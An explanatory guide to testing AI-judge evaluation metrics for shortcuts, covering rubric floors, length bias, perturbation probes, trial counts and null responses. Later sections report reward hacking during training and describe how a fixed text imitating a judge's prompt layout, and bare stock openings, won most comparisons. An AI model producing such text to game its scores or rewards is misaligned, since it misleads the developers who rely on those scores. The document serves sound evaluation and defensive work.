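# Testing an evaluation metric for shortcuts: null responses, withheld responses and perturbations

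## What an evaluation instrument is and why agreement with people does not clear it

An evaluation instrument, or metric, is everything that turns an AI system's response into a score. Developers use these scores to compare models, to decide which version to release, and sometimes to reward a model during training. Much of what people ask of AI systems has no answer key, so a second AI model often does the scoring, and its mistakes affect any decision based on the score. A probe is a test of the instrument whose right outcome the tester knows in advance, like checking a kitchen scale with a known weight.

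### From item to score

An evaluation starts with an item (a question or task) and a system's response to it. Something then compares the response with a standard, code extracts the result, and a formula turns the results into a number.

The standard is often a rubric, a list of written criteria. A judge, which is a language model that scores or compares responses, applies it. For example, an invented rubric for a user who asks what to do about a parent's chest pain might have three criteria: tells the user to call an ambulance (5 points), asks about other symptoms (3) and advises rest (2). The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. A response that meets only the last two gets 5 points out of 10, or 0.5, even though it doesn't mention an ambulance. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, uses weighted criteria in this way. Rubrics can also list faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement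 Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines a version in which the score is the total weight of the desirable criteria a response meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chatbots, gives the judge an instruction and two responses in random order, one from the model being tested and one from a fixed reference model. Code extracts the preference from the judge's reply, and the average preference over all instructions is the model's win rate.

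Similarity metrics such as BERTScore need no judge. BERTScore compares a response with a human-written reference using numerical representations of their words, and its raw values run high. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) used it to score five models' answers to Reddit questions. The answers scored between 85.3% and 86.6%, only one to three points more than when they were paired with the wrong questions.

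For code, the instrument is usually a program that runs tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that removes duplicates from a list. The checking program runs the function on ten stored lists and awards 1 if all ten outputs are right. This instrument can fail even though it doesn't use a language model. If none of the ten lists contains a duplicate, a function that returns its input unchanged passes.

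The parser, the code that reads the judge's verdict, can also introduce errors. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parser that looked for the string CORRECT first. INCORRECT contains that string, so the parser recorded every "incorrect" verdict as "correct", and a very small model appeared to answer 100% of a set of trivia questions correctly. The researchers caught the bug because they had read transcripts containing wrong answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a length limit cut off one judge's replies before the verdict at the end, which left about 24% of them unreadable. The judge's own output can also be inconsistent. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues dropped one model from part of their study because its written reasoning often didn't match the score it returned.

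*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge by six components: the exact model version, the template that formats its input, the rubric, the settings for generating text, the parser, and the software that serves the model. "We used model X as the judge" is therefore an incomplete description. Changing any component produces a different judge, and earlier test results may no longer apply to it.

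### Reliability and validity

An instrument is reliable if it gives the same input the same score each time, and valid if the score tracks the quality its builders want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea of validity to psychological testing, where researchers needed a way to assess tests of things they could not verify directly, such as personality.

Judges are not fully reliable, and can give different verdicts on the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges compare the same pairs of responses repeatedly and found that about 14% of verdicts changed on average. A minority of questions produced most of these changes, and the rate for the median question was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Taking the majority verdict over repeated judgments would help with this kind of noise.

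A judge can give consistent verdicts without being valid. One that always picks the first response it sees is perfectly reliable, but its verdicts don't measure quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a milder case among 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study. They also showed it every pair in both orders, so each position should have received half of the wins. The first position's share was 19 points away from half, the largest gap among the 21 judges.

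Agreement among several judges is no better as a substitute. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges and three human annotators rated answers about human-rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another far more than the humans did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Part of the reason must be that the humans barely agreed, which makes their average noisy. But the judges clearly agreed with one another for some reason other than matching the human ratings.

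### What agreement with people leaves open

Researchers usually address these problems by checking the instrument against human raters. If a judge picks the same response as the raters in, say, 80% of cases, they take that as evidence that it tracks what people care about.

Suppose people have marked the better response in each of 100 pairs, and in 75 of them the better response is also the longer one. Thorough answers usually take more words than lazy ones. A rule that always picks the longer response would then agree with people 75% of the time. Length here is a shortcut, a feature that affects the score but isn't the quality the score should measure.

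The rule is easy to spot because everyone knows how it works, but a judge that relies partly on length is harder to spot. The table compares three instruments on the 100 pairs and on a second batch where the longer response is better in only 40 of 100 pairs, under the assumption that each instrument keeps the same accuracy within each type of pair.

| Instrument | Right, of 75 pairs where longer is better | Right, of 25 pairs where shorter is better | Agreement, first batch | Agreement, second batch |
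|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the longer response | 75 | 0 | 75% | 40% |
| Weighs content only | 60 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Weighs content, leans on length | 72 | 12 | 84% | 67% |

Anyone choosing by agreement with people on the first batch would pick the third instrument, even though it does no better than chance on pairs where the shorter response is better. Such pairs are too rare to lower its overall agreement much.

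Correcting for chance doesn't expose the shortcut, because the word-counting rule agrees with people more often than chance would. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the better response appears equally often on either side, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and the rule gets (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. That looks respectable next to a result on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human votes, where Norman and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.48 for a judge with 85% raw agreement. (Chance explains only part of the drop from 85%. With three equally common verdicts, 85% would correct to about 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which their raw figure leaves out.)

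The invented rule has a real counterpart in AlpacaEval's documentation, which lists an evaluator called "longest" that always picks the longer output. It agrees with the majority of human raters 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human and 69.2% for the best judge listed. It also has zero variance, so it would do very well on any reliability test. Ranking whole systems exposes the shortcut. The evaluator's correlation with the human ranking is 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the best judge, although with only nine systems neither number is precise.

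Length is only the simplest shortcut. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short character sequences. These predictors matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, where guessing would match 50%. The builders of RewardBench, another common test set, tried to prevent the length shortcut by requiring preferred responses to be no longer than rejected ones. This reversed the shortcut, so picking the shorter response is right on 59.7% of its pairs. A third set, RM-Bench, whose builders deliberately varied the style of every response, came out much closer to chance at 54.7%.

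Numbers like these have two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. Good responses may really tend to have a certain look, as in the invented case, or the raters may be taking the shortcut themselves. If the raters are taking it, a judge that faithfully copies their ratings will copy the shortcut too. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation applies to MT-Bench.

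Some of the evidence on judges is more reassuring. All 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested showed almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011), at least under one set of instructions. This doesn't make agreement on such test sets stronger evidence, because a judge with a length bias could also have scored well on them.

### When the link breaks

A shortcut that works on today's responses can fail later, because scores change what developers build. AlpacaEval's creators knew about its preference for length and at first left it alone, because people showed a similar preference in the data they had. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, systems could exploit the preference well beyond what human raters would probably have rewarded. In one test, a model's win rate against its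 own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible. Only the prompt had changed, though some of the added detail may have been useful.

Training a model on a judge's score automatically favors responses that the judge wrongly credits. Mahmoud and colleagues started with a cheap judge that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical rubric criteria. They then trained a model to raise that judge's scores, and at regular intervals examined the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the first check and 65% by the end. The 82.9% agreement described the judge fairly on responses from before training, but was a poor guide to what it would reward afterwards. With a judge that agreed with the panel 92.1% of the time, the share of new credits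 rejected stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge is therefore worth paying for, though a sizeable part of the apparent progress was still false.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a starker case. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers had grown fourfold, but shortening them by 42% recovered none of the lost score. The paper attributes much of the drop to adding up points, the same arithmetic that gave the chest-pain response half marks: a model can skip the one decision that matters and earn the points back with easy advice. An AI judge produced both sets of scores, so this isn't a clinical finding. The damage also doesn't appear in every domain, since judges shown no rubric strongly preferred the trained model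 in writing tasks.

### Two questions to put to the instrument

Dev and colleagues write that agreement on a small validation set gives "limited assurance". According to *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, neither reliability nor a good fit with human preferences shows whether a response can score highly while violating the rubric's purpose. Testing for this requires responses that natural data rarely contain, so the tester has to make them.

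The work addresses two questions. The first is whether the score can be produced without reading a real answer. Constant responses have topped leaderboards, and nonsense essays have earned good marks. The second is whether the score survives perturbation, meaning that it stays the same when someone changes what shouldn't matter and moves when someone changes what should.

Neither question is enough alone. A metric that gives every response 7 out of 10 passes every invariance test, because its score never changes when a response is rephrased, reformatted or doubled in length. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. A null response, one that contains no answer, exposes the flaw because it also gets 7.

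The word-counting rule shows the opposite pattern. It correctly gives a blank page the lowest possible score. Its fault appears only when someone pads a mediocre answer with filler and the padded answer outscores a good one.

A perturbation test needs both edits that should change a judge's verdict and edits that should not, and judges are much better at handling the second kind. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims and had people confirm which edits made a claim overreach its evidence. Seven judges, mostly small and inexpensive models, kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

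Researchers can also run tests like these before training does damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes one on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Adding the name of a relevant item, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9.

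## Planning the test: what the score should follow, what it should ignore, and how many trials

Unless the tester writes down beforehand what the score should do, it is easy to explain away almost any result.

### The claim and the two lists

Planning starts with the claim the score is meant to support. Evaluators should write down why and exactly what they are measuring before they run anything, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes.

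The claim matters because a fault can ruin one use of a score and barely affect another. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges marked 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their marks all correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their average marks differed by up to 219 points. A harsh judge may still be usable for picking the better of two essays, but not for deciding who passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed with one cheap judge.

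Take an invented case. A company has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and an AI judge marks every answer against the same ten criteria:

1. answers the question the user asked
2. states the main risk
3. gives a correct dose or dose limit
4. names warning signs to look out for
5. says what to do if they appear
6. says when to ask a pharmacist or doctor
7. does not recommend more than the labeled dose
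8. does not recommend stopping a prescribed medicine without medical advice
9. does not recommend a drug that interacts with one the user takes
10. does not recommend taking someone else's prescription

Each criterion is worth 0.1, so scores run from 0 to 1. The company wants to claim that version B of the chatbot gives better medical advice than version A, and will release B if B's average score is at least 0.03 higher.

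The tester now lists the features that must affect the score and those that must not. Describing each feature as a change to an answer helps, because the change can then be used as a probe.

| Change to a good answer | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Delete the correct dose | Fall by at least 0.1 |
| Multiply the dose by ten | Fall by at least 0.1 |
| Add advice to stop a prescribed medicine | Fall by at least 0.1 |
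| Replace the whole answer with "Thank you for your question." | Fall to 0 |
| Turn the paragraphs into bullet points | Stay the same |
| Write "acetaminophen" for "paracetamol" (the same drug) | Stay the same |
| Repeat the advice in a closing paragraph | Stay the same |

Some features, such as plain wording, are harder to place. Plain wording would belong on the "follow" list if the company wanted to claim that patients can understand the advice. But none of the ten criteria mentions wording, so this rubric couldn't support that claim, which is better to find out before running the test.

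The edits also have to do what the list says they do. A model asked to turn an answer into bullet points may drop a warning, in which case the score should fall. Usami and colleagues left 51 pairs of differently worded answers out of their results because nobody had independently confirmed that the two answers in each pair were equally good. For code, they ran both versions of each function on every input the task allowed and kept the pairs whose outputs always matched.

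### Freezing the instrument

Usami and colleagues define a judge as a whole configuration. The tester therefore records every part of it and keeps it unchanged until the last probe is done, because small changes can have large effects.

The rubric is probably the part to guard most carefully. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), judge models marked security reports against yes/no checklists, and a report passed only if it met every check. Hand-written checklists passed 96% to 98% of the correct reports. Model-written checklists passed only 2% to 8% of them, mostly because they included requirements that weren't in the task. Switching between three judge models moved these figures by only a few points, though all three were versions of Claude. The frozen record should include the scoring formula, because allowing a report to miss one check raised the pass rate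 for correct reports under one model-written checklist from 5.6% to 69.4%.

Prompt layout can also affect the result. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that mark AI agents' use of software tools, restructuring the judge's prompt changed the result by more than 5 percentage points for one pairing of judge and tested model. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed one judge's results by at most 0.6 points.

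The model version is the hardest part to keep fixed, because the provider controls it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and every version change shifted the scores. One upgrade lowered the average mark by 133 points on identical essays, which would have looked like a sharp decline in the students' writing. A provider also withdrew one of the 12 judges mid-study.

The practical defense against score shifts is to keep a fixed set of responses and rescore them whenever something may have changed. Scoring 20 essays under both versions was enough to reliably detect four of Sunkavalli's five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

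### Measuring the noise

A frozen judge can still give the same response different scores on different runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that a model's output can therefore depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch. This happens even at temperature zero, where the output should in theory be fixed.

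The tester measures this noise by scoring unchanged responses several times with the judge being tested, since a noise figure from a different judge is not much use. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs. It found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts differed between two runs at temperature zero, depending on the judge and the benchmark. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

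Repeated runs can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. If the provider stores replies and reuses them for identical requests, the repeated scores are copies and don't show how much the judge varies. Adding a meaningless random number to each prompt avoids this by making every request different.

Noise that is negligible for one criterion adds up over ten. Suppose the medication judge changes 2% of its criterion verdicts from one run to the next, independently of one another. The chance that all ten verdicts on an answer stay the same is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so about 18% of answers would get at least one different verdict without any edit. If a tester turned 100 answers into bullet points and 18 of them got a different verdict, that would be no evidence that the formatting affected the judge.

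Asgari and colleagues show why this baseline is needed. When they moved the same check into a longer or shorter checklist, 2.1% to 3.5% of the judge's answers changed. Rerunning a single checklist unchanged also changed between 0% and 3.2% of answers, so the first result may not be an effect of checklist length.

Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but not a judge's consistent harshness. If the company plans to report an average of five runs, the probes should test that average.

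### Setting the pass marks

The tester sets the pass marks before running any probe and should base them on the decision at stake. The company will release version B for a gain of 0.03. If bullet points alone could add that much, formatting could decide the release, so the tester might require an edit that shouldn't matter to shift the score by less than 0.015 on average, half the gain needed for release. Each edit that should lower the score might have to do so in at least 90% of answers. The tester might also allow the fixed sentence an average score of at most 0.05 and cap unreadable verdicts at 1%.

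Thresholds like these are partly arbitrary, but fixing them early stops the tester from moving them later. Usami and colleagues required that a judge's rate of picking the better answer have a lower confidence bound of at least 75%. One configuration came out at 74.5%, which they recorded as a miss. They also capped invalid replies at 1%, and another judge exceeded that cap by wrapping 211 of its 612 replies in formatting marks that the parser didn't accept. They could easily have stripped the marks, but that would have changed the instrument mid-test, so they certified nothing for that judge.

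The plan should also include a rule for missing scores and scores that aren't on the scale. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested five judges for a dental hygiene coach. One returned values between the permitted steps for 8% of its scores. Another left out at least one score for 10% of the responses, and its gaps clustered in the longer prompts. Dropping such cases without reporting them could make a judge that fails on difficult material look better than it is.

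A pass mark set in advance can still be too vague. Sunkavalli preregistered the claim that judges would be as accurate as a second trained human rater, but didn't say on how many of the four sets of English essays this had to hold. The best judge met the standard on one set. Sunkavalli disclosed both readings and counted the result as a failure. DeShong and colleagues chose a precise cutoff, but only after seeing the results. They disclosed this and showed that any cutoff from two to six metrics out of seven would have led to the same decisions, which is about the best repair available at that point.

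### How many trials

Suppose a probe runs *n* times and the instrument never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time.

| Trials, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an instrument failing 10% of the time has a clean run |
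|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 16 | 17% | 19% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 102 | 2.9% | 0.002% |

Ten samples per test, the number Dev and colleagues used for most of their tests, are therefore too few to show that a judge is reliable. A judge that passes all ten could still have a failure rate of one in four. If a judge gets 8 out of 10, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 44% to 97%, so ranking it above a judge that got 6 would be a mistake. Ten samples can still expose a serious fault, since a judge that fails nine of the ten almost certainly fails more than half the time.

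Failures raise the number of trials needed. To show that the failure rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 trials with no failures, 93 with one or 124 with two. One of Usami and colleagues' judges failed twice in a test with 102 pairs of duplicate answers. Its observed failure rate was only 2%, and its true rate could easily be below 5%, but the test did not show this because the upper bound was 6.0%.

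The tester should also work out how often a good instrument would pass. With a 5% limit and 102 trials, a judge whose true failure rate is 2% would pass only about 39% of the time. The medication test's looser limit of 10% is easier to meet. With 100 answers, the upper bound stays below 10% for up to four failures, so the same judge would pass about 95% of the time.

All of this assumes that the test items resemble the ones the instrument will be used on. An instrument can also pass overall but do poorly on one type of item. One of Usami and colleagues' judges met both of their criteria on 485 items. But it picked the benchmark's preferred answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons on the items about following precise instructions, under the stricter of two prompts. If the company cares especially about drug interactions, it needs enough questions about them to test them separately.

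### Comparing each answer with itself

The judge should score each answer both before and after editing. Both versions answer the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison.

For yes/no verdicts, the standard tool is McNemar's test, which uses only the answers whose verdict changed after the edit. If the edit has no effect, changes from yes to no should be as likely as changes from no to yes. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

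Suppose the judge marks 100 answers on criterion 4, warning signs, before and after the switch to bullet points. The number that meet it rises from 60 to 69, because 12 verdicts change from unmet to met and 3 change the other way. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen by chance 3.5% of the time (*p* = 0.035). A tester who treated the two sets of verdicts as unrelated samples would get *p* = 0.18 from the same data and probably find no effect. Kübler and colleagues work out a typical case, in which a model gets half its answers right and 10% of the verdicts change. Ignoring the pairing in that case overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

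With fewer than six changed verdicts, the test can't give a *p*-value below the usual 0.05, even if every change goes the same way. Asgari and colleagues let a model revise a checklist for judging summaries. Ten good summaries that had passed the old checklist failed the new one, and none changed the other way, which gives a *p*-value of 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.002. With a more restricted revision, four good summaries went from pass to fail and none changed the other way, which gives 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125.

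McNemar's test detects only a net shift in verdicts. If adding bullet points turned ten verdicts from unmet to met and ten from met to unmet, the test would show no effect, even though the edit may have changed a fifth of the verdicts. The tester should therefore also compare the share of verdicts that change after the edit with the share that change on a rerun without it.

A non-significant result also doesn't show that an edit is harmless, because a small test detects very little. To show that an edit is harmless, the whole confidence interval for the average shift must lie within the pass mark. In the medication example, with noise of 2% per criterion, the difference between two scores of the same answer has a standard deviation of about 0.045. Over 100 answers, the standard error of the average is a tenth of that, or 0.0045. That can be enough answers for a pass mark of 0.015, but a mark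 of 0.005 would need many more.

### Many variants and many probes

Rewording the answers to ten medication questions twelve ways each is not a sound way to reach 100 trials. It gives 120 scores, but they are not independent, because if the judge misreads one question, it will probably fail on all twelve versions.

The usual correction divides the number of scores by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per question and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a question are, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 120 scores count as about 18 independent trials. If none of them failed, the upper bound would be about 15%, compared with 2.5% for 120 independent trials. If the variants always pass or fail together, the scores count as only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

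For this reason, Usami and colleagues treat the task as the unit and never count repeated calls or swapped orders as extra trials. A tester with a fixed budget should usually use more questions, with one variant of each.

Running more probes makes a false alarm more likely. If an instrument has no faults and each of 20 independent probes has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Holm's method corrects for this. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of probes, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. With three edits that should leave the score alone, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05 / 3, or 0.017. The bullet-point result of 0.035 wouldn't be significant if it were the smallest of the three.

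In Sunkavalli's study, correcting for the judges' harshness seemed to reverse the ranking of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges compared. But none of the reversals was larger than chance could produce among that many pairs.

Passes need the same care, because a faulty metric will eventually pass a probe by luck if it is tested on enough of them. The medication test has three edits that should each lower the score in at least 90% of answers. Applying the stricter threshold of 0.017 to each edit reduces the permitted failures from four in 100 answers to three.

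Testing 100 questions with five plain runs and one run for each of the seven changes in the table takes 1,200 judge calls. These should not take long, since one of the judges Usami and colleagues ran on their own hardware completed 612 calls in under five minutes. Writing the altered answers and having someone check them will take much longer.

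## Giving an AI judge responses with no answer in them

A tester can work out part of a null response's score by hand before running any judge. On the medication rubric, an empty answer fails the first six criteria because it states no risk, gives no dose and so on. But it meets the other four because it doesn't recommend too high a dose or someone else's prescription. A judge that makes no mistakes therefore gives it 4 out of 10, or 0.4.

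The null floor is the average score that null responses receive. When a rubric gives credit for avoiding faults, the floor for an item is the weight of its "does not" criteria divided by the total weight. The test plan set a maximum average score of 0.05 for the response "Thank you for your question.", but no judge can meet that limit with this rubric.

Most rubrics contain fewer criteria of this kind. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a count for RubricHub, a widely used training dataset, in which 90.2% of criteria require something to be present and 8.6% require something to be absent. With equal weights, RubricHub's floor would average about 0.09. Individual items can have much higher floors, so the floor is worth calculating for each one.

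### What the floor changes

The floor makes weak answers look better than they are. An answer that meets three of the first six medication criteria and commits no faults scores 0.7, though it contains only half of what it should.

One remedy is to deduct points for faults instead of awarding points for avoiding them. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, does this, so an empty response earns nothing from its negative criteria. If the medication rubric gave a point for each of the first six criteria, subtracted one for each fault and divided the total by six, the empty answer would get 0 and the answer that scored 0.7 would get 0.5.

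Each new score equals (10 × old score − 4) / 6, so the ranking of answers stays the same, as does the ranking of chatbots by average score. An answer with more faults than merits still scores below a blank one, which seems right for medical advice.

Automatically giving blank responses a zero can change which version of a chatbot ranks higher. *RuACT* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, counts all criteria as unmet if it can't extract a usable answer from the response. Suppose version A of the chatbot averages 0.71, while version B averages 0.78 when it answers but returns nothing to one user in ten. Under the original rubric, which gives blanks 0.4, B's overall average is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.742, and the company releases it. If blanks get 0, B's average is 0.702, and the company doesn't release it. However, "Thank you for your question." may well count as a usable answer,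 in which case it would still get 0.4.

The wording of a criterion also affects the floor. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives credit for each pitfall a response avoids, but its judge counts a pitfall as committed if the response leaves out something the pitfall requires. An empty response would avoid the pitfall "recommends stopping a prescribed medicine" but commit the pitfall "fails to warn against stopping a prescribed medicine".

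### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's

After calculating the floor by hand, the tester runs the judge on the null responses. If the average score differs from the floor, the difference must come from the judge or the code around it. A matching average doesn't prove that the judge scored correctly, because errors can cancel out.

Suppose the judge scores empty answers to 100 questions. It should mark 600 criteria as unmet (six per question) and 400 as met. If it wrongly marks 60 of the 600 as met and 60 of the 400 as unmet, the average score is (60 + 340) / 1,000 = 0.40, which equals the calculated floor even though 12% of the verdicts are wrong. The tester should therefore check individual verdicts against the correct ones, as well as comparing the average with the floor.

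A judge may also return no verdict, which the tester should record separately from a score of zero. Rerunning the item doesn't always produce a verdict. When DeShong and colleagues reran the missing items at temperature zero on the judges they hosted themselves, the same scores were missing again.

For some items, the right response is to say nothing or refuse. One criterion in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a study of cheaper replacements for LLM judges, accepts a refusal only if the request is genuinely harmful. If someone asks the medication chatbot how to alter a prescription, a fixed refusal is a good answer and should score well. If the dose depends on the patient's age and the question leaves it out, the right response may be to ask for it. The tester should mark such items in advance and report them separately, or a correct judge will appear to have a high null floor.

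The null responses need the same check. "Please ask your pharmacist" arguably meets criterion 6, so a correct judge could give it 0.5 even though it looks empty.

### A ladder of null responses

Null responses vary in how much effort and intent it takes to produce them. The table lists them roughly in that order.

| Null response | What a score above the calculated floor suggests |
|---|---|
| A blank, a punctuation mark or text about something else | The code mishandles empty input, or the judge isn't checking for an answer |
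| A stock opening that promises an answer and then stops | The judge gives credit for the look of an answer |
| A fixed paragraph that praises its own accuracy | The judge believes what a response says about itself |
| Text that addresses the grader or imitates the layout of its prompt | The judge doesn't keep the response apart from its own instructions |

The tester submits each null response as the answer to every question and reports the results for each null response separately. Pooling the results could hide a serious weakness to one kind of text behind good results on the rest. Usami and colleagues also kept empty inputs separate from ordinary text when they tested pairwise judges.

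Which kinds of null response to test depends on where the real responses come from. A crash can produce a blank response, and a length limit can cut an answer off after its opening, so every AI judge should handle both. Self-praise and text aimed at the judge matter most when the people submitting responses gain from a high score. They also matter when the score is a training reward, because training can produce such text without anyone intending it.

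### A fixed response that topped AlpacaEval

The best-known null test used AlpacaEval 2.0. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "models" that each returned the same text for all 805 instructions. The judge, GPT-4-1106-preview (a version of GPT-4 from late 2023), compared the text with a real model's answer to each instruction.

The researchers tried texts that contained claims of accuracy and completeness or requests for a high rating, and each won less than 1% of comparisons.

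A text that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt did much better. It made the judge misidentify where the real responses began and ended, so the judge compared two fake, empty responses instead. The researchers designed the text to win in either position, then improved it by automated search on a different set of instructions, so it didn't depend on knowing the benchmark's questions.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
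|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text imitating the prompt | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| The same, optimized | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified real model, October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

Arena-Hard-Auto is another benchmark that compares responses in pairs, while MT-Bench scores each response separately. The researchers adapted the text to each benchmark's prompt.

These figures come from one judge that is now old and don't show how a current model would do. Tests on two Llama 3 judges may be more useful. The unoptimized text won less than 3% of comparisons against them after length correction, but versions optimized against those judges won about 95%. A judge that resists a text written for a different judge has therefore passed only a weak test. Keeping the exact prompt secret may not help much. A text optimized on reworded versions of the prompt still won 92%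 of comparisons when the smaller Llama judge used the original.

### Why the length correction raised the score

The correction was supposed to make AlpacaEval harder to game, but it raised the optimized text's win rate by almost ten points. Dubois and colleagues designed it to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

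log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of winning. The model term represents how good the model is overall, the length term represents the effect of the difference in length, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected win rate.

The length correction is reasonable for a real model. When GPT-4 is told to be concise, the correction raises its win rate from 22.9% to 41.9%, because the judge had been marking it down for brevity. But the regression adjusts for length in the same way whether a short response did well because it was good or because it confused the judge. For the unoptimized text, this raised the odds of winning from about 1.5 to 1 (59.5%) to about 3.3 to 1 (76.8%).

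Dubois and colleagues had anticipated a related trick, in which a developer deliberately cuts off answers to questions the model handles badly so that the correction will attribute the losses to length. They guarded against this by limiting how much the length term could explain, but that limit doesn't help when the short response wins.

Correcting for one shortcut can therefore increase how much another raises the score. A tester who adds a correction should score the null responses again with the correction applied.

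### Stock openings that pass as correct answers

Much simpler null responses can also fool a judge, even one that is given the right answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with reference answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each response matched the reference, and the smaller model received a reward for each yes.

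Early in training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only the same short heading introducing its thought process. Nearly all its other replies were similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of the replies as correct. The judge had accepted some empty openings and training had made them more common, without anyone designing an attack.

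The researchers then tested ten null responses on five datasets with about 18,000 questions in total. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were stock openings, including a one-word heading in four languages. Every question had a reference answer, so the judge should always have answered no. The rubric didn't guarantee a minimum score, and every yes was a false positive.

The table gives the false-positive rates for eight of the judges, and their agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses (Cohen's kappa) where the researchers measured it.

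| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not measured |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
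| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not measured |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted more than four times as many null responses. The agreement scores didn't reveal this problem because they were measured on ordinary responses, which were real attempts at an answer.

Averages can also mislead. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted fewer than 10% of null responses overall but accepted one opening for 87% of the problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Claude Sonnet 4's highest acceptance rate was for a blank space, the simplest null response. A tester should therefore report the worst result as well as the average, and should test simple null responses even if the judge has rejected harder ones.

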